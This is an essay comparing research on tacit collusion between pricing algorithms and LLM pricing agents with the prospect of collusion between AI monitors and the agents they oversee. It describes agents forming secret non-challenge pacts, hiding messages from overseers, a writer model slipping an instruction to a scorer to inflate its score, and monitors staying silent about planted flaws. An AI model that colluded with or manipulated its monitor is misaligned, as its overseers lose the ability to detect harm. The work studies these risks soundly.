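# Does evidence of collusion between pricing algorithms tell us about collusion between AI monitors and the agents they oversee?

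## What is being compared, and what would it mean for evidence to carry over?

Firms collude when they act together instead of competing as they should, and their customers pay more as a result. Since 2020, a series of experiments has shown that pricing algorithms can come to collude without being told to. AI developers have meanwhile started using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and some researchers worry that a monitor and the agent it oversees could also collude, against the people who rely on the monitoring. Part of the evidence for this worry comes from the pricing experiments. How strongly they support it depends on how similar the two situations are and on what the evidence is meant to prove.

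### The two settings

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, gives a simple example of the market case. Several sellers on an online marketplace each have an AI agent, a system that acts by itself towards a goal, set prices to maximise that seller's own profit margin. The marketplace forbids price collusion, and anyone who read the sellers' messages to each other would find nothing wrong. But over many price changes, each agent concludes that rivals will match a price cut, shrinking everyone's margin, and will often follow a price rise. Prices then go up without anyone having agreed to raise them.

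*Tacit collusion* is cooperation against a third party's interest that arises without an explicit agreement. A cartel whose members meet and fix a price colludes explicitly. Tacit collusion needs no meeting, so firms that leave their market decisions to learning algorithms could collude this way without intending to or knowing it, as *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out.

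Suppose two sellers can each charge a low price or a high one. If both charge the low price, each earns 10 a round. If both charge the high price, each earns 15. If one undercuts the other, it earns 20 and the other earns 4. The *competitive price* is the price at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price (game theorists call it the Nash price). Here it is the low price, since a seller who raises its price alone drops from 10 to 4. The high price is *supracompetitive*, meaning above the competitive price. The sellers' *joint gain* is what they earn together by colluding beyond what they would earn without it, here 30 − 20 = 10 a round. Collusion is difficult because each seller could raise its own earnings from 15 to 20 in the current round by undercutting the other.

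In the monitoring case, a company has an AI agent write software. A second AI system reads the code, perhaps along with a log of how the agent produced it, and is supposed to report any problems. The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom both systems work. The first system is the *overseen agent*, and the second is the *monitor*. If the monitor detects a flaw that the agent planted but doesn't report it, the company ships the flawed software.

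Each pricing agent has its own principal, and successful collusion benefits those principals as well as their agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes. The customers lose. A monitor and the agent it checks usually share a principal, who loses if they collude. It is also much less obvious how to measure a monitor's gain from collusion. A seller's gain shows up in its accounts, but any number chosen to represent how well a monitor is doing has to be justified.

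The two literatures use the word "monitoring" for different things. In game theory it concerns what players can observe of each other's moves, while in AI security it means that a separate system watches the players. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) had to explain both senses before stating its results. When an economist says that good monitoring helps a cartel, they mean that the members are watching one another, not that anyone is overseeing them.

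### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines *collusion* as "unwanted cooperation", meaning that AI agents cooperate when people do not want them to. This is the broadest definition in common use. The paper distinguishes collusion from two failures that can occur when people do want the agents to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, the agents share one objective but still fail to work together. For example, two driving models, one trained on American conventions and the other on Indian ones, yielded to opposite sides and failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations. In *conflict*, the agents' objectives only partly overlap.

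The taxonomy's collusion category places no condition on the agents' objectives, which matters for oversight. Economists usually apply the term to rivals, who must overcome the incentive to compete before they can collude. Hammond and colleagues also include agents whose interests never conflicted, as long as someone had reason to want them not to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research, *Collusion*, adopts the same wording, "undesired cooperation", and *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, applies the idea to cooperative teams, which had no competition to suppress.

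In everyday English, collusion has a stricter meaning, which is a secret agreement. This definition suits oversight because a monitor that plans to report an agent can tell the agent so, but one that plans to keep quiet can't tell the principal. However, it excludes the sellers, who made no agreement and whose prices are public. It also fits badly with the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that those agents only rarely seemed to be hiding from humans.

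Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried for something more exact. They began with the usual ingredients (secret agreement, intention, mutual benefit at someone else's expense) and kept only the last, on the grounds that the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the parties hide it or mean it. Write π for how everyone behaves at the outset, π′ for how they behave afterwards, and U for how well a given player does. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if

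U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim,

with at least two colluders and at least one victim. It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The two sellers pass the weak test at once: 15 beats 10 for each of them, and the customers pay more. They fail the strong test if they meet only once, because either would then do better by undercutting.

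Whether a monitor's silence counts as collusion under this definition depends on U. If silence leaves the monitor no better off, it is not collusion, however badly the principal fares. Rose and colleagues object that language models may have no coherent utilities, and that what matters is the harm as an outside party judges it. Their working definition therefore requires that the agents communicated and then took harmful actions. They count watching what another agent has done as communication, so the definition covers tacit collusion. They would also have liked to require that the communication caused the harm, but dropped this because one usually cannot rerun events to find out.

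*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* gives another definition, in which an agent colludes when it fails to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. This definition requires neither secrecy nor gain.

The differences between these definitions matter because each covers different cases. The table applies them to four cases. In the third, the monitor shows *leniency*, meaning that it judges the agent more favourably than the evidence warrants. In the fourth, the two systems make a *correlated error*, a mistake that both make because they are alike.

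| Definition | Sellers keep prices high without any messages | Monitor and agent have a hidden deal that pays both | Monitor is lenient; no deal, and no benefit to itself | Monitor and agent miss the same flaw because they are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted cooperation (Hammond and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if leniency counts as cooperating | No |
| Secret agreement (everyday sense) | No | Yes | No | No |
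| Colluders gain, victim loses (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Only if both happen to gain |
| Communication, then harmful action (Rose and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, since the causal test is gone |
| Departure from assigned role (*Mitigating collusive self-preference*) | Only if competing is part of the role | Yes | Yes, if dealing with the agent caused it | No |

Everyone would count a hidden deal as collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports something close to one in a bluffing game where players may challenge each other's claims. Language-model agents that had accepted a secret channel used it to promise not to challenge one another, and 73.7% of their messages contained such a pact. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their scores roughly tripled, from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game.

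The sellers and the lenient monitor are hard to fit under one definition of collusion. Pricing experiments can count as evidence about lenient monitors only if the definition covers both, and the definitions that cover both do so by leaving out what the parties gain.

A more deflationary view is that "collusion" just means cooperation that the speaker dislikes. Suppose a monitor catches an agent attacking the company's servers and alerts a human, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human are better off, and the agent is worse off. Taken literally, the weak test implies that the monitor and the human have colluded against the agent. Nobody would call this collusion, but only because everyone is on the company's side. A monitor always cooperates with someone, either with the principal by reporting or with the agent by staying silent, and both may use the same abilities.

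This view is largely right about the word "collusion". The behavior is still worth studying, because a monitor's silence harms its principal whatever we call it. But using the same word for pricing algorithms and AI monitors is not evidence that the same thing causes both behaviors. Both can be unwanted cooperation and still have different causes.

### Why put them under one heading?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) is the fullest attempt to treat the two kinds of collusion together. It lists five kinds of defence that human institutions use (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance) and proposes a counterpart to each for AI agents. Its examples of AI collusion include pricing algorithms and language models that hide messages inside ordinary text to keep them from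 an overseer.

Their view of the monitor is less settled. At one point they recommend overseer agents because such agents "have no stake in the primary reward", which would rule out the monitor as a colluder. Later they warn of "meta-level collusion", in which working agents "manipulate or corrupt" the systems that oversee them. But manipulating a monitor is different from cooperating with it. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a language model writing film reviews for an AI scorer tried in 4% of cases to slip it an instruction to return an absurdly high score, and the scorer, whose scale ran from 0 to 10, returned 1,000. The writer tricked the scorer, and we can learn little about this kind of manipulation from evidence about cartels.

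Still, there is a good reason for the common heading, and Hammond and colleagues come close to stating it. Markets and oversight schemes both work only as long as certain parties do not cooperate. Customers get low prices in a market because sellers compete. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe set one AI system to check, test or argue against another, and these rely on the systems not sharing an objective. In both cases, if the parties do cooperate, the failure may show no outward sign. This similarity is substantial, but it concerns what people lose when the parties cooperate and leaves open how they would come to do so. Idowu and colleagues do not explain this either, and they describe their analysis as conceptual, not empirical.

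### Three claims that could carry over

A finding about pricing algorithms *carries over* if we can expect it to hold in AI oversight because its cause is also present there. Pricing research contains at least three kinds of claim, and each needs a different kind of support.

The most modest claim is that collusion is possible, and one sound demonstration is enough to establish it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors found that simple learning algorithms came to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. This refutes the view that AI agents collude only when told to, or only when they can communicate. It does not show that a monitor and an agent can collude. Showing that would take either a demonstration in an oversight setting or an argument that all the conditions that were sufficient for the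 sellers to collude are present there. Even the much shorter step from laboratory to real market is disputed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes the objection that such results are artefacts of stylised experiments and may not last where there are many firms or conditions change fast.

A stronger claim is about how the collusion comes about. The abstract of Calvano's study, reprinted in *More on algorithmic culture*, attributes it to punishment, in which a seller's price cut is followed by a spell of low prices and then a gradual return to cooperation. High prices alone are not proof of punishment, since *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can also arise when neither seller's strategy contains a threat. A claim about mechanism therefore needs an intervention, such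 as forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how its rival responds. To carry the claim over to oversight, one must show that the same mechanism could operate there. If the mechanism is punishment, the monitor and the agent must each be able to make the other worse off later, and each must have some reason to care about being made worse off.

Another kind of claim is that a given condition or remedy changes how much collusion occurs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of language-model agents collude readily on price, but that pairing a language model with a simpler trial-and-error learner prevents collusion, because the simpler learner cannot interpret the signals in the language model's prices. Applying such a claim to monitors and agents ideally requires testing them with and without the condition. Without that test, we need reasons to think the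 remedy would interrupt the same process. Idowu and colleagues caution that a design that stops collusion in a simulated marketplace could be useless or harmful in another kind of system.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a monitor might favour an agent for reasons unrelated to punishment. Collusion in the wide sense would then be possible without the mechanism from the pricing experiments, and a remedy that works by making punishment harder would have no effect. A remedy might also work in both settings without anyone knowing why.

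The argument against applying any of the evidence from pricing algorithms to AI monitors rests on three alleged differences. First, sellers collude for profit, while a monitor has no profit motive and may have no joint gain to share with the agent. Second, a firm chooses to pursue profit, while a monitor and an agent get their objectives from training. Third, pricing agents interact repeatedly as equals and watch each other's prices, while a monitor judges an agent that does not judge it back, sometimes only once. If there were no joint gain, that would cast doubt even on the claim that collusion is possible. The different pattern of interaction might rule out punishment as the mechanism without undermining that claim.

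## What has been shown about pricing agents?

Most of the evidence on collusion between pricing algorithms comes from one simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested simple learning algorithms in it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and other researchers have since reused it to test newer algorithms and language models. The researchers mostly agree that prices often end up above the competitive level, but they disagree about why.

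### Two learning algorithms in a simulated market

Two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to make. In every round both choose a price at the same moment, from a list of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each customer then buys from one seller or the other, or buys nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

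and its profit per customer in the market is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. A seller that raises its price loses some of its customers but not all of them. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 a round for every 100 customers. If a single monopolist owned both sellers, it would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn 33.75 on each.

To place a result between these two extremes, Calvano and colleagues used a measure called *profit gain*:

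Δ = (π̄ − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller once learning has finished, πN is the competitive profit and πM is the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. The sellers reached about 0.85, which is an average profit of roughly 32 per seller per round for every 100 customers.

The sellers used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the previous round (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. A cell holds the algorithm's estimate, Q, of the total profit it will make, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. After each round the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

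new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next row)

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, is the weight the seller gives to profit one round later, or the seller's *patience*. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest value in the next row is 5.20. The round's experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

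Each algorithm explores by sometimes picking a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it would never find out what the other prices earn. It explores often at first and less over time. The session ends when neither algorithm has changed its preferred price in any row for 100,000 rounds. Neither algorithm starts with any information about the demand formula, and their instructions don't mention collusion.

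After the algorithms had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues made one of them cut its price for a single round, to whatever level would earn it the most in that round, and then let both carry on. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign of a *reward-punishment strategy*, which means cooperating while the other side does and making it worse off for a time after it stops.

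Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced this result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, training 1,024 new pairs of sellers in the same market. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival's price fell on average from about 1.78 to 1.47, the competitive price. In 98% of pairs, prices then returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the seller gained 3.5 per 100 customers in the round of the cut and lost 20.8 in later rounds, after discounting. Calvano and colleagues also found that their result held when sellers had different costs or demand, when there were more sellers, and when the market contained some randomness.

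### Petrol stations in Germany

Results from a simulated market may not apply to real ones, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. In the best-known field study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021; journal version 2024) examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

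Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because it expects a good year, and its margins would then have risen anyway. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which influence whether a station adopts the software but should depend less on conditions around that station.

Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations adopted. In a working-paper version, Assad and three co-authors estimated the increase at 9% for stations with competitors, and at 28% for two-station markets where both had adopted. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version, which also found that margins in three-station markets rose only if all three stations adopted.

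Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, as they should have if it had only improved predictions of demand. This suggests that margins rose because competition weakened. It is harder to say how it weakened, because the researchers could not force a station to cut its price and watch how its neighbour responded, as Calvano's team could. Harrington also notes that many German stations bought their software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two competing stations may therefore have been running the same program, whose design could have kept both prices up even if neither copy had learned to retaliate.

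### Punishment or poor exploration?

Under Harrington's earlier definition, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, high prices alone are not collusion. Firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. Papers in this literature often distinguish *genuine* collusion, where reward and punishment keep prices high, from *spurious* collusion, where the algorithms "merely fail to find the undercutting that would pay" (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025).

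The second possibility is that a seller could earn more by undercutting but has not learned this. A Q-learner has to undercut often enough, and in the right situations, for the relevant cells of its table to become accurate. As exploration fades, it stops trying. If both sellers happen to be charging high prices at that point, they may keep doing so indefinitely, each with an outdated estimate of what a lower price would earn. Abada and Lambin (2023) gave this explanation for the high prices that Q-learners reach.

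Some earlier experiments support them, according to the survey in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's paper. Asker and colleagues tested algorithms that optimized only for the current round. Prices fell to the competitive level when these algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Hansen and colleagues found high prices among algorithms that had no means of punishment. These results show that high prices can arise without punishment, though neither rules it out in Calvano's experiment.

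The most direct challenge comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves. After reproducing the response to a price cut, they forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded in much the same way, with a sharp cut followed by a return to the old prices. Epivent and Lambin had already reported the same thing. A strategy that punishes every departure from the usual price is possible in theory, but it would be odd for a cartel to start a price war because one member raised its price.

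After learning stops, each seller's next price depends only on the last pair of prices, so the two sellers move through the 225 possible price pairs along fixed paths. In 89% of seller pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final pattern. These sellers would have gone back to their usual prices after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence that the cut was "punished" and then "forgiven".

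Their last test concerns deterrence, meaning whether the rival's expected response makes it unprofitable to leave the high price. Calvano's team had tested a single price cut, after which the seller returned to its old behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the best plan against each rival, allowing for the rival's reactions in every later round. Such a plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In a smaller set of five pairs, trained until they met Calvano's stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. So the rival's response made a single cut unprofitable, but other ways of undercutting would still have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because neither seller ever tries these.

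Some pricing algorithms do learn to punish deviations from collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer learning algorithm that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. Its sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the rest, profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a Q-learner that had settled on cooperating with a rival that cooperated and punishing a deviation for exactly one round. A competitor facing that rule does better by colluding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote punishment rules by hand into the same 225-row table, and these worked, which shows that the table can represent effective punishments.

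Learning algorithms can thus acquire real punishment strategies, but Calvano's forced price cut is not enough to show that they have. Part of the same objection applies to Frick's 36%, which also concerns deviations that last one round. Calvano's experiment does show that a price cut usually provokes another, but it remains doubtful whether the prospect of that response keeps Q-learners' prices high.

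### What happens when a Q-learner meets a new rival?

If a Q-learner had learned a general strategy for colluding, it should also collude with algorithms it did not train with. Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) tested this by pairing algorithms from separate training sessions, with their learning switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the sessions had differed only in their random starting points, yet the new pairs on average returned to competitive prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that each algorithm had adapted too closely to its training partner. When they let each algorithm see only its own last price, the new pairs still colluded.

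Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale. They measured how far prices had moved from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1). The original pairs averaged 0.669, or about 20% above the competitive price, and the new pairs averaged 0.134, or about 4% above it. Even sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price failed to maintain that price when paired with each other.

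Calvano's team had also changed the sellers' partners, but let the algorithms keep learning. Profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds. So changing partners breaks up collusion between Q-learners, but not necessarily permanently. The sellers earn less in the meantime, which is one reason to doubt that firms would use such algorithms in this way.

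### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need this long training in the market. They have already learned something about business from their training text, and can start setting sensible prices within a few rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was also an AI, and the agents could not exchange messages.

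The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first version (P1) added that it should not undermine profitability. The second (P2) encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions. Pairs of P2 agents charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15% above the competitive price. Pairs of P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

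Both P1 and P2 agents knew that lower prices attract customers. Fish and colleagues asked 20 new agents of each kind, and all of them answered correctly. The wording of the prompts seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew, since P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices stable and P2 agents wrote more about undercutting. A similar effect appeared in auctions. Bidders whose instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose instructions stressed that high bids win more often.

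Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average than it had in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. These changes are small next to a monopoly markup of about 0.92, and the agents seldom mentioned price wars unprompted (239 of 88,419 sentences). But because the experiment changed the notes directly, it is good evidence that concern about price wars contributes to the high prices.

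The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that when one seller's price was lower by 1, its rival's next price was lower by about 0.10 under P1 and 0.02 under P2. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. Under this demand formula, a seller who cared only about the next round and expected its rival's price to stay the same would lower its own price by about 0.4 for every 1 that its rival had cut. Only an experiment that forces one seller to cut its price, as Calvano's team did, could show whether the rival's response goes beyond ordinary competition.

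The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test on GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original experiment. With the P1 instructions, its average profit was 27.2 per 100 customers, a profit gain of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still colluded in the outcome sense, but less than GPT-4 had. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 before testing remedies. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but the average P2 price was below the competitive level, and only 76% of the P1 runs ended above it. Whether and how much language models collude depends on the model as well as on the wording of the instructions.

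A seller who wanted to avoid collusion could not rely on asking the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues put that question to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, it replied that it would not lead a user into collusion, because that would be illegal and unethical.

### Patience and differences between sellers

Economic theory gives a precise reason why patience should matter. Suppose that both sellers charge a high price until one of them undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Undercutting then brings a gain now and a loss in every later round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and three co-authors, derives the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last:

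δ̄ = (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

The two sellers earn 15 each by colluding, 10 each by competing, and 20 by undercutting, so the threshold is (20 − 15) / (20 − 10) = 0.5. A seller will undercut if it gives next round's profit less than half the weight of this round's. The threshold rises if a seller might not notice that it has been undercut. With a chance ρ of detection, the denominator becomes 5 + 5ρ, so a one-in-five chance of detection raises the threshold to 0.83.

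Keppo's team tested these predictions in Calvano's market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The instructions gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a discount factor of 0, so myopic agents were supposed to consider only the current round. The team ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and repeated some pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. The table shows how far final prices were above or below the competitive price of 1.47.

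| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | +10% | +36% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% | −29% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | +2% | not tested |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | +8% | not tested |
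| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | +21% | not tested |

The order of the first three rows fits the theory for both models, but the sizes of the effects fit less well for GPT-5-mini. Two truly self-interested myopic sellers would charge the competitive price, but GPT-5-mini's myopic sellers charged barely more than their costs. Its patient sellers charged more than the theory predicts, and much more than the competitive price, with an average of 2.31. At that price, the demand formula gives each seller a profit of about 24 per 100 customers, hardly more than the 22.3 it would earn under competition and far less than a monopolist's 33.75. The instruction to be patient seems to have made the agents favour high prices in general, without working out how high a price was worth charging.

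Fish and colleagues found no effect from a milder instruction. When they told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for the otherwise similar P2 agents. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often than the P2 agents' plans did. The results may differ from Keppo's because Keppo's myopic agents were told to ignore the future entirely, while these agents still had to maximise profit over many rounds. So far, the evidence that patience has an effect comes from comparing agents that give the future a lot of weight with agents that give it none.

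Keppo's team attribute the low prices against Q-learners to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's signals, but the change of rival may also explain them. Each Q-learner had learned to set prices with another Q-learner before it met the language model, and Q-learners stop colluding when they face a new rival, even if it is another Q-learner. Rematched Q-learners set prices about 4% above the competitive level, between the 2% and 8% in the table. The Q-learner that kept learning also had only 1,000 rounds to adapt, while Calvano's had needed tens of thousands. To show whether the difference between the algorithms matters in itself, the experiment would have needed a pair of rematched Q-learners for comparison. The 2% and 8% are also based on the lower of the two prices in the last round, so they slightly understate how high prices were.

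Other differences between agents mattered less. A larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek colluded almost as well as two large ones, but took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set a price and the smaller one gradually followed. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the P2 agent earned more by charging slightly less than its rival.

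Keppo's team also increased the number of patient sellers and reported that prices fell from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 3% above it with five. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers as their baseline, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. With five sellers, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, and the average price of 1.51 was still about 15% above that. Adding sellers therefore did not restore competition, although the five sellers never settled on a stable price.

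### When the cheapest seller takes the whole market

In all these experiments, a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. Collusion should be harder to maintain if every customer buys from the cheapest seller, because either of two colluding sellers could then take the whole market, instead of sharing it, by charging slightly less. Competition should push the price down almost to cost.

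In October 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, began by pairing seven standard learning algorithms in every combination for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. When both sellers used UCB, however, prices stayed close to the highest allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not use the rival's price, so it is hard to see how either seller could have been punishing the other for undercutting. This is another sign that high prices need not involve punishment.

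When Bichler and colleagues set up language models much as Fish and colleagues had, the models kept prices high in the same market. The agents named a price every round and could see the full history of both sellers' prices. Customers got only 15% of the total benefit from trade. In a different setup, the agents saw a summary of their own past results but not their rival's prices, and they chose probabilities for different prices, which applied for 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell quickly, and customers got 95% of the benefit.

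In further experiments in Calvano's market, asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary each cut the price increase by roughly half. Agents with full histories and visible prices discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war with it, compared with only 3–6% for agents with summaries and hidden prices. These results agree with the 7% price increase that Keppo's team found when one seller could not see the other's prices, and they are what one would expect if collusion depends on noticing what the other side does.

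Hiding a rival's prices from an agent does not reliably prevent high prices, though. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could also charge a high price as long as it stayed slightly below the first. When both could see prices, the same two kinds of agent earned 98% of the monopoly profit between them. These are single runs, so they show only that two agents with quite different setups can keep prices high together, not how often they do.

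Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They calculated what some sellers could have gained by charging other prices if their rivals had carried on as before. But they did not test whether a language model could have earned more by behaving differently, given how its rival would react. Their results therefore strengthen the evidence that language models can reach high prices, but add no evidence about punishment.

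### Five findings to test

These experiments support five findings, some much more strongly than others. Researchers could also test these findings on monitors and the agents they oversee.

1. Agents can come to act against a third party's interest without any instruction to do so and without exchanging messages. This is the best-supported finding. It holds for Q-learners and for several language models, though not for every model under every set of instructions.

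2. Agents retaliate when the other side stops cooperating. Q-learners do respond to a price cut with a price cut, but it is doubtful that this is what keeps their prices high. For language models, there is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices and only weak evidence of retaliation itself.

3. Small changes in wording can change how much agents collude, even when they leave the agent's goal and its knowledge of the market the same. Two research teams have found this with different models, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between them.

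4. Agents collude more when they care more about the future. Instructions to ignore the future entirely lowered prices in two models, while a milder preference for earlier profit had no visible effect in another.

5. Collusion weakens when the agents differ. This seems to be true of differences in patience and often of differences in what each agent can see, but not of differences in model size. Differences in the type of algorithm may matter as well, but the experiments have not separated their effect from that of meeting an unfamiliar partner.

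## Do a monitor and an agent have anything to gain from colluding?

The two sellers in the earlier example both gain from colluding, although each could earn more in any one round by undercutting the other. A monitor has no customers who would pay it more for keeping quiet about an agent's misconduct, so the monitor and the agent may have no joint gain from colluding, depending on what the monitor is rewarded for.

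### A game between an agent and a monitor

Economists have long used *inspection games* to study tax audits and policing, where inspecting is costly and people break rules when they expect to get away with it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same idea to AI oversight. The agent (their "solver") either behaves or misbehaves. The monitor (their "auditor") either audits the work, which reveals what the agent did, or lets it through. Their payoffs have six parts:

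- r_A is the agent's reward if an audit finds nothing wrong or if no audit takes place.
- r_M is the agent's lower reward if an audit exposes misbehaviour.
- Ω is the extra benefit the agent gets from misbehaving, whether or not the monitor catches it.
- r_catch is the monitor's reward for exposing misbehaviour.
- r_fp is the monitor's loss from auditing an agent that behaved.
- r_audit is the cost of any audit.

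These are mostly training rewards. When Agarwal and colleagues write that a reward gives an agent an incentive, they mean that training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent thinks about rewards.

Suppose that r_A is 10, r_M is 0, Ω is 2, r_catch is 5, r_fp is 3 and r_audit is 1. The payoffs for one round are then as follows.

| | Monitor audits | Monitor does not audit |
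|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves | Agent 10, monitor −4 | Agent 10, monitor 0 |
| Agent misbehaves | Agent 2, monitor 4 | Agent 12, monitor 0 |

Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better by switching. If the monitor doesn't audit, the agent does better by misbehaving (12 instead of 10). If the agent misbehaves, the monitor does better by auditing (4 instead of 0). If the monitor audits, the agent does better by behaving, and if the agent behaves, the monitor does better by not auditing. The only equilibrium is therefore *mixed*, which means that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good on average.

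Let m be the probability that the monitor audits. Behaving always earns the agent r_A, while misbehaving earns it r_A + Ω − m(r_A − r_M) on average. These are equal when

m = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 2 / 10 = 0.2.

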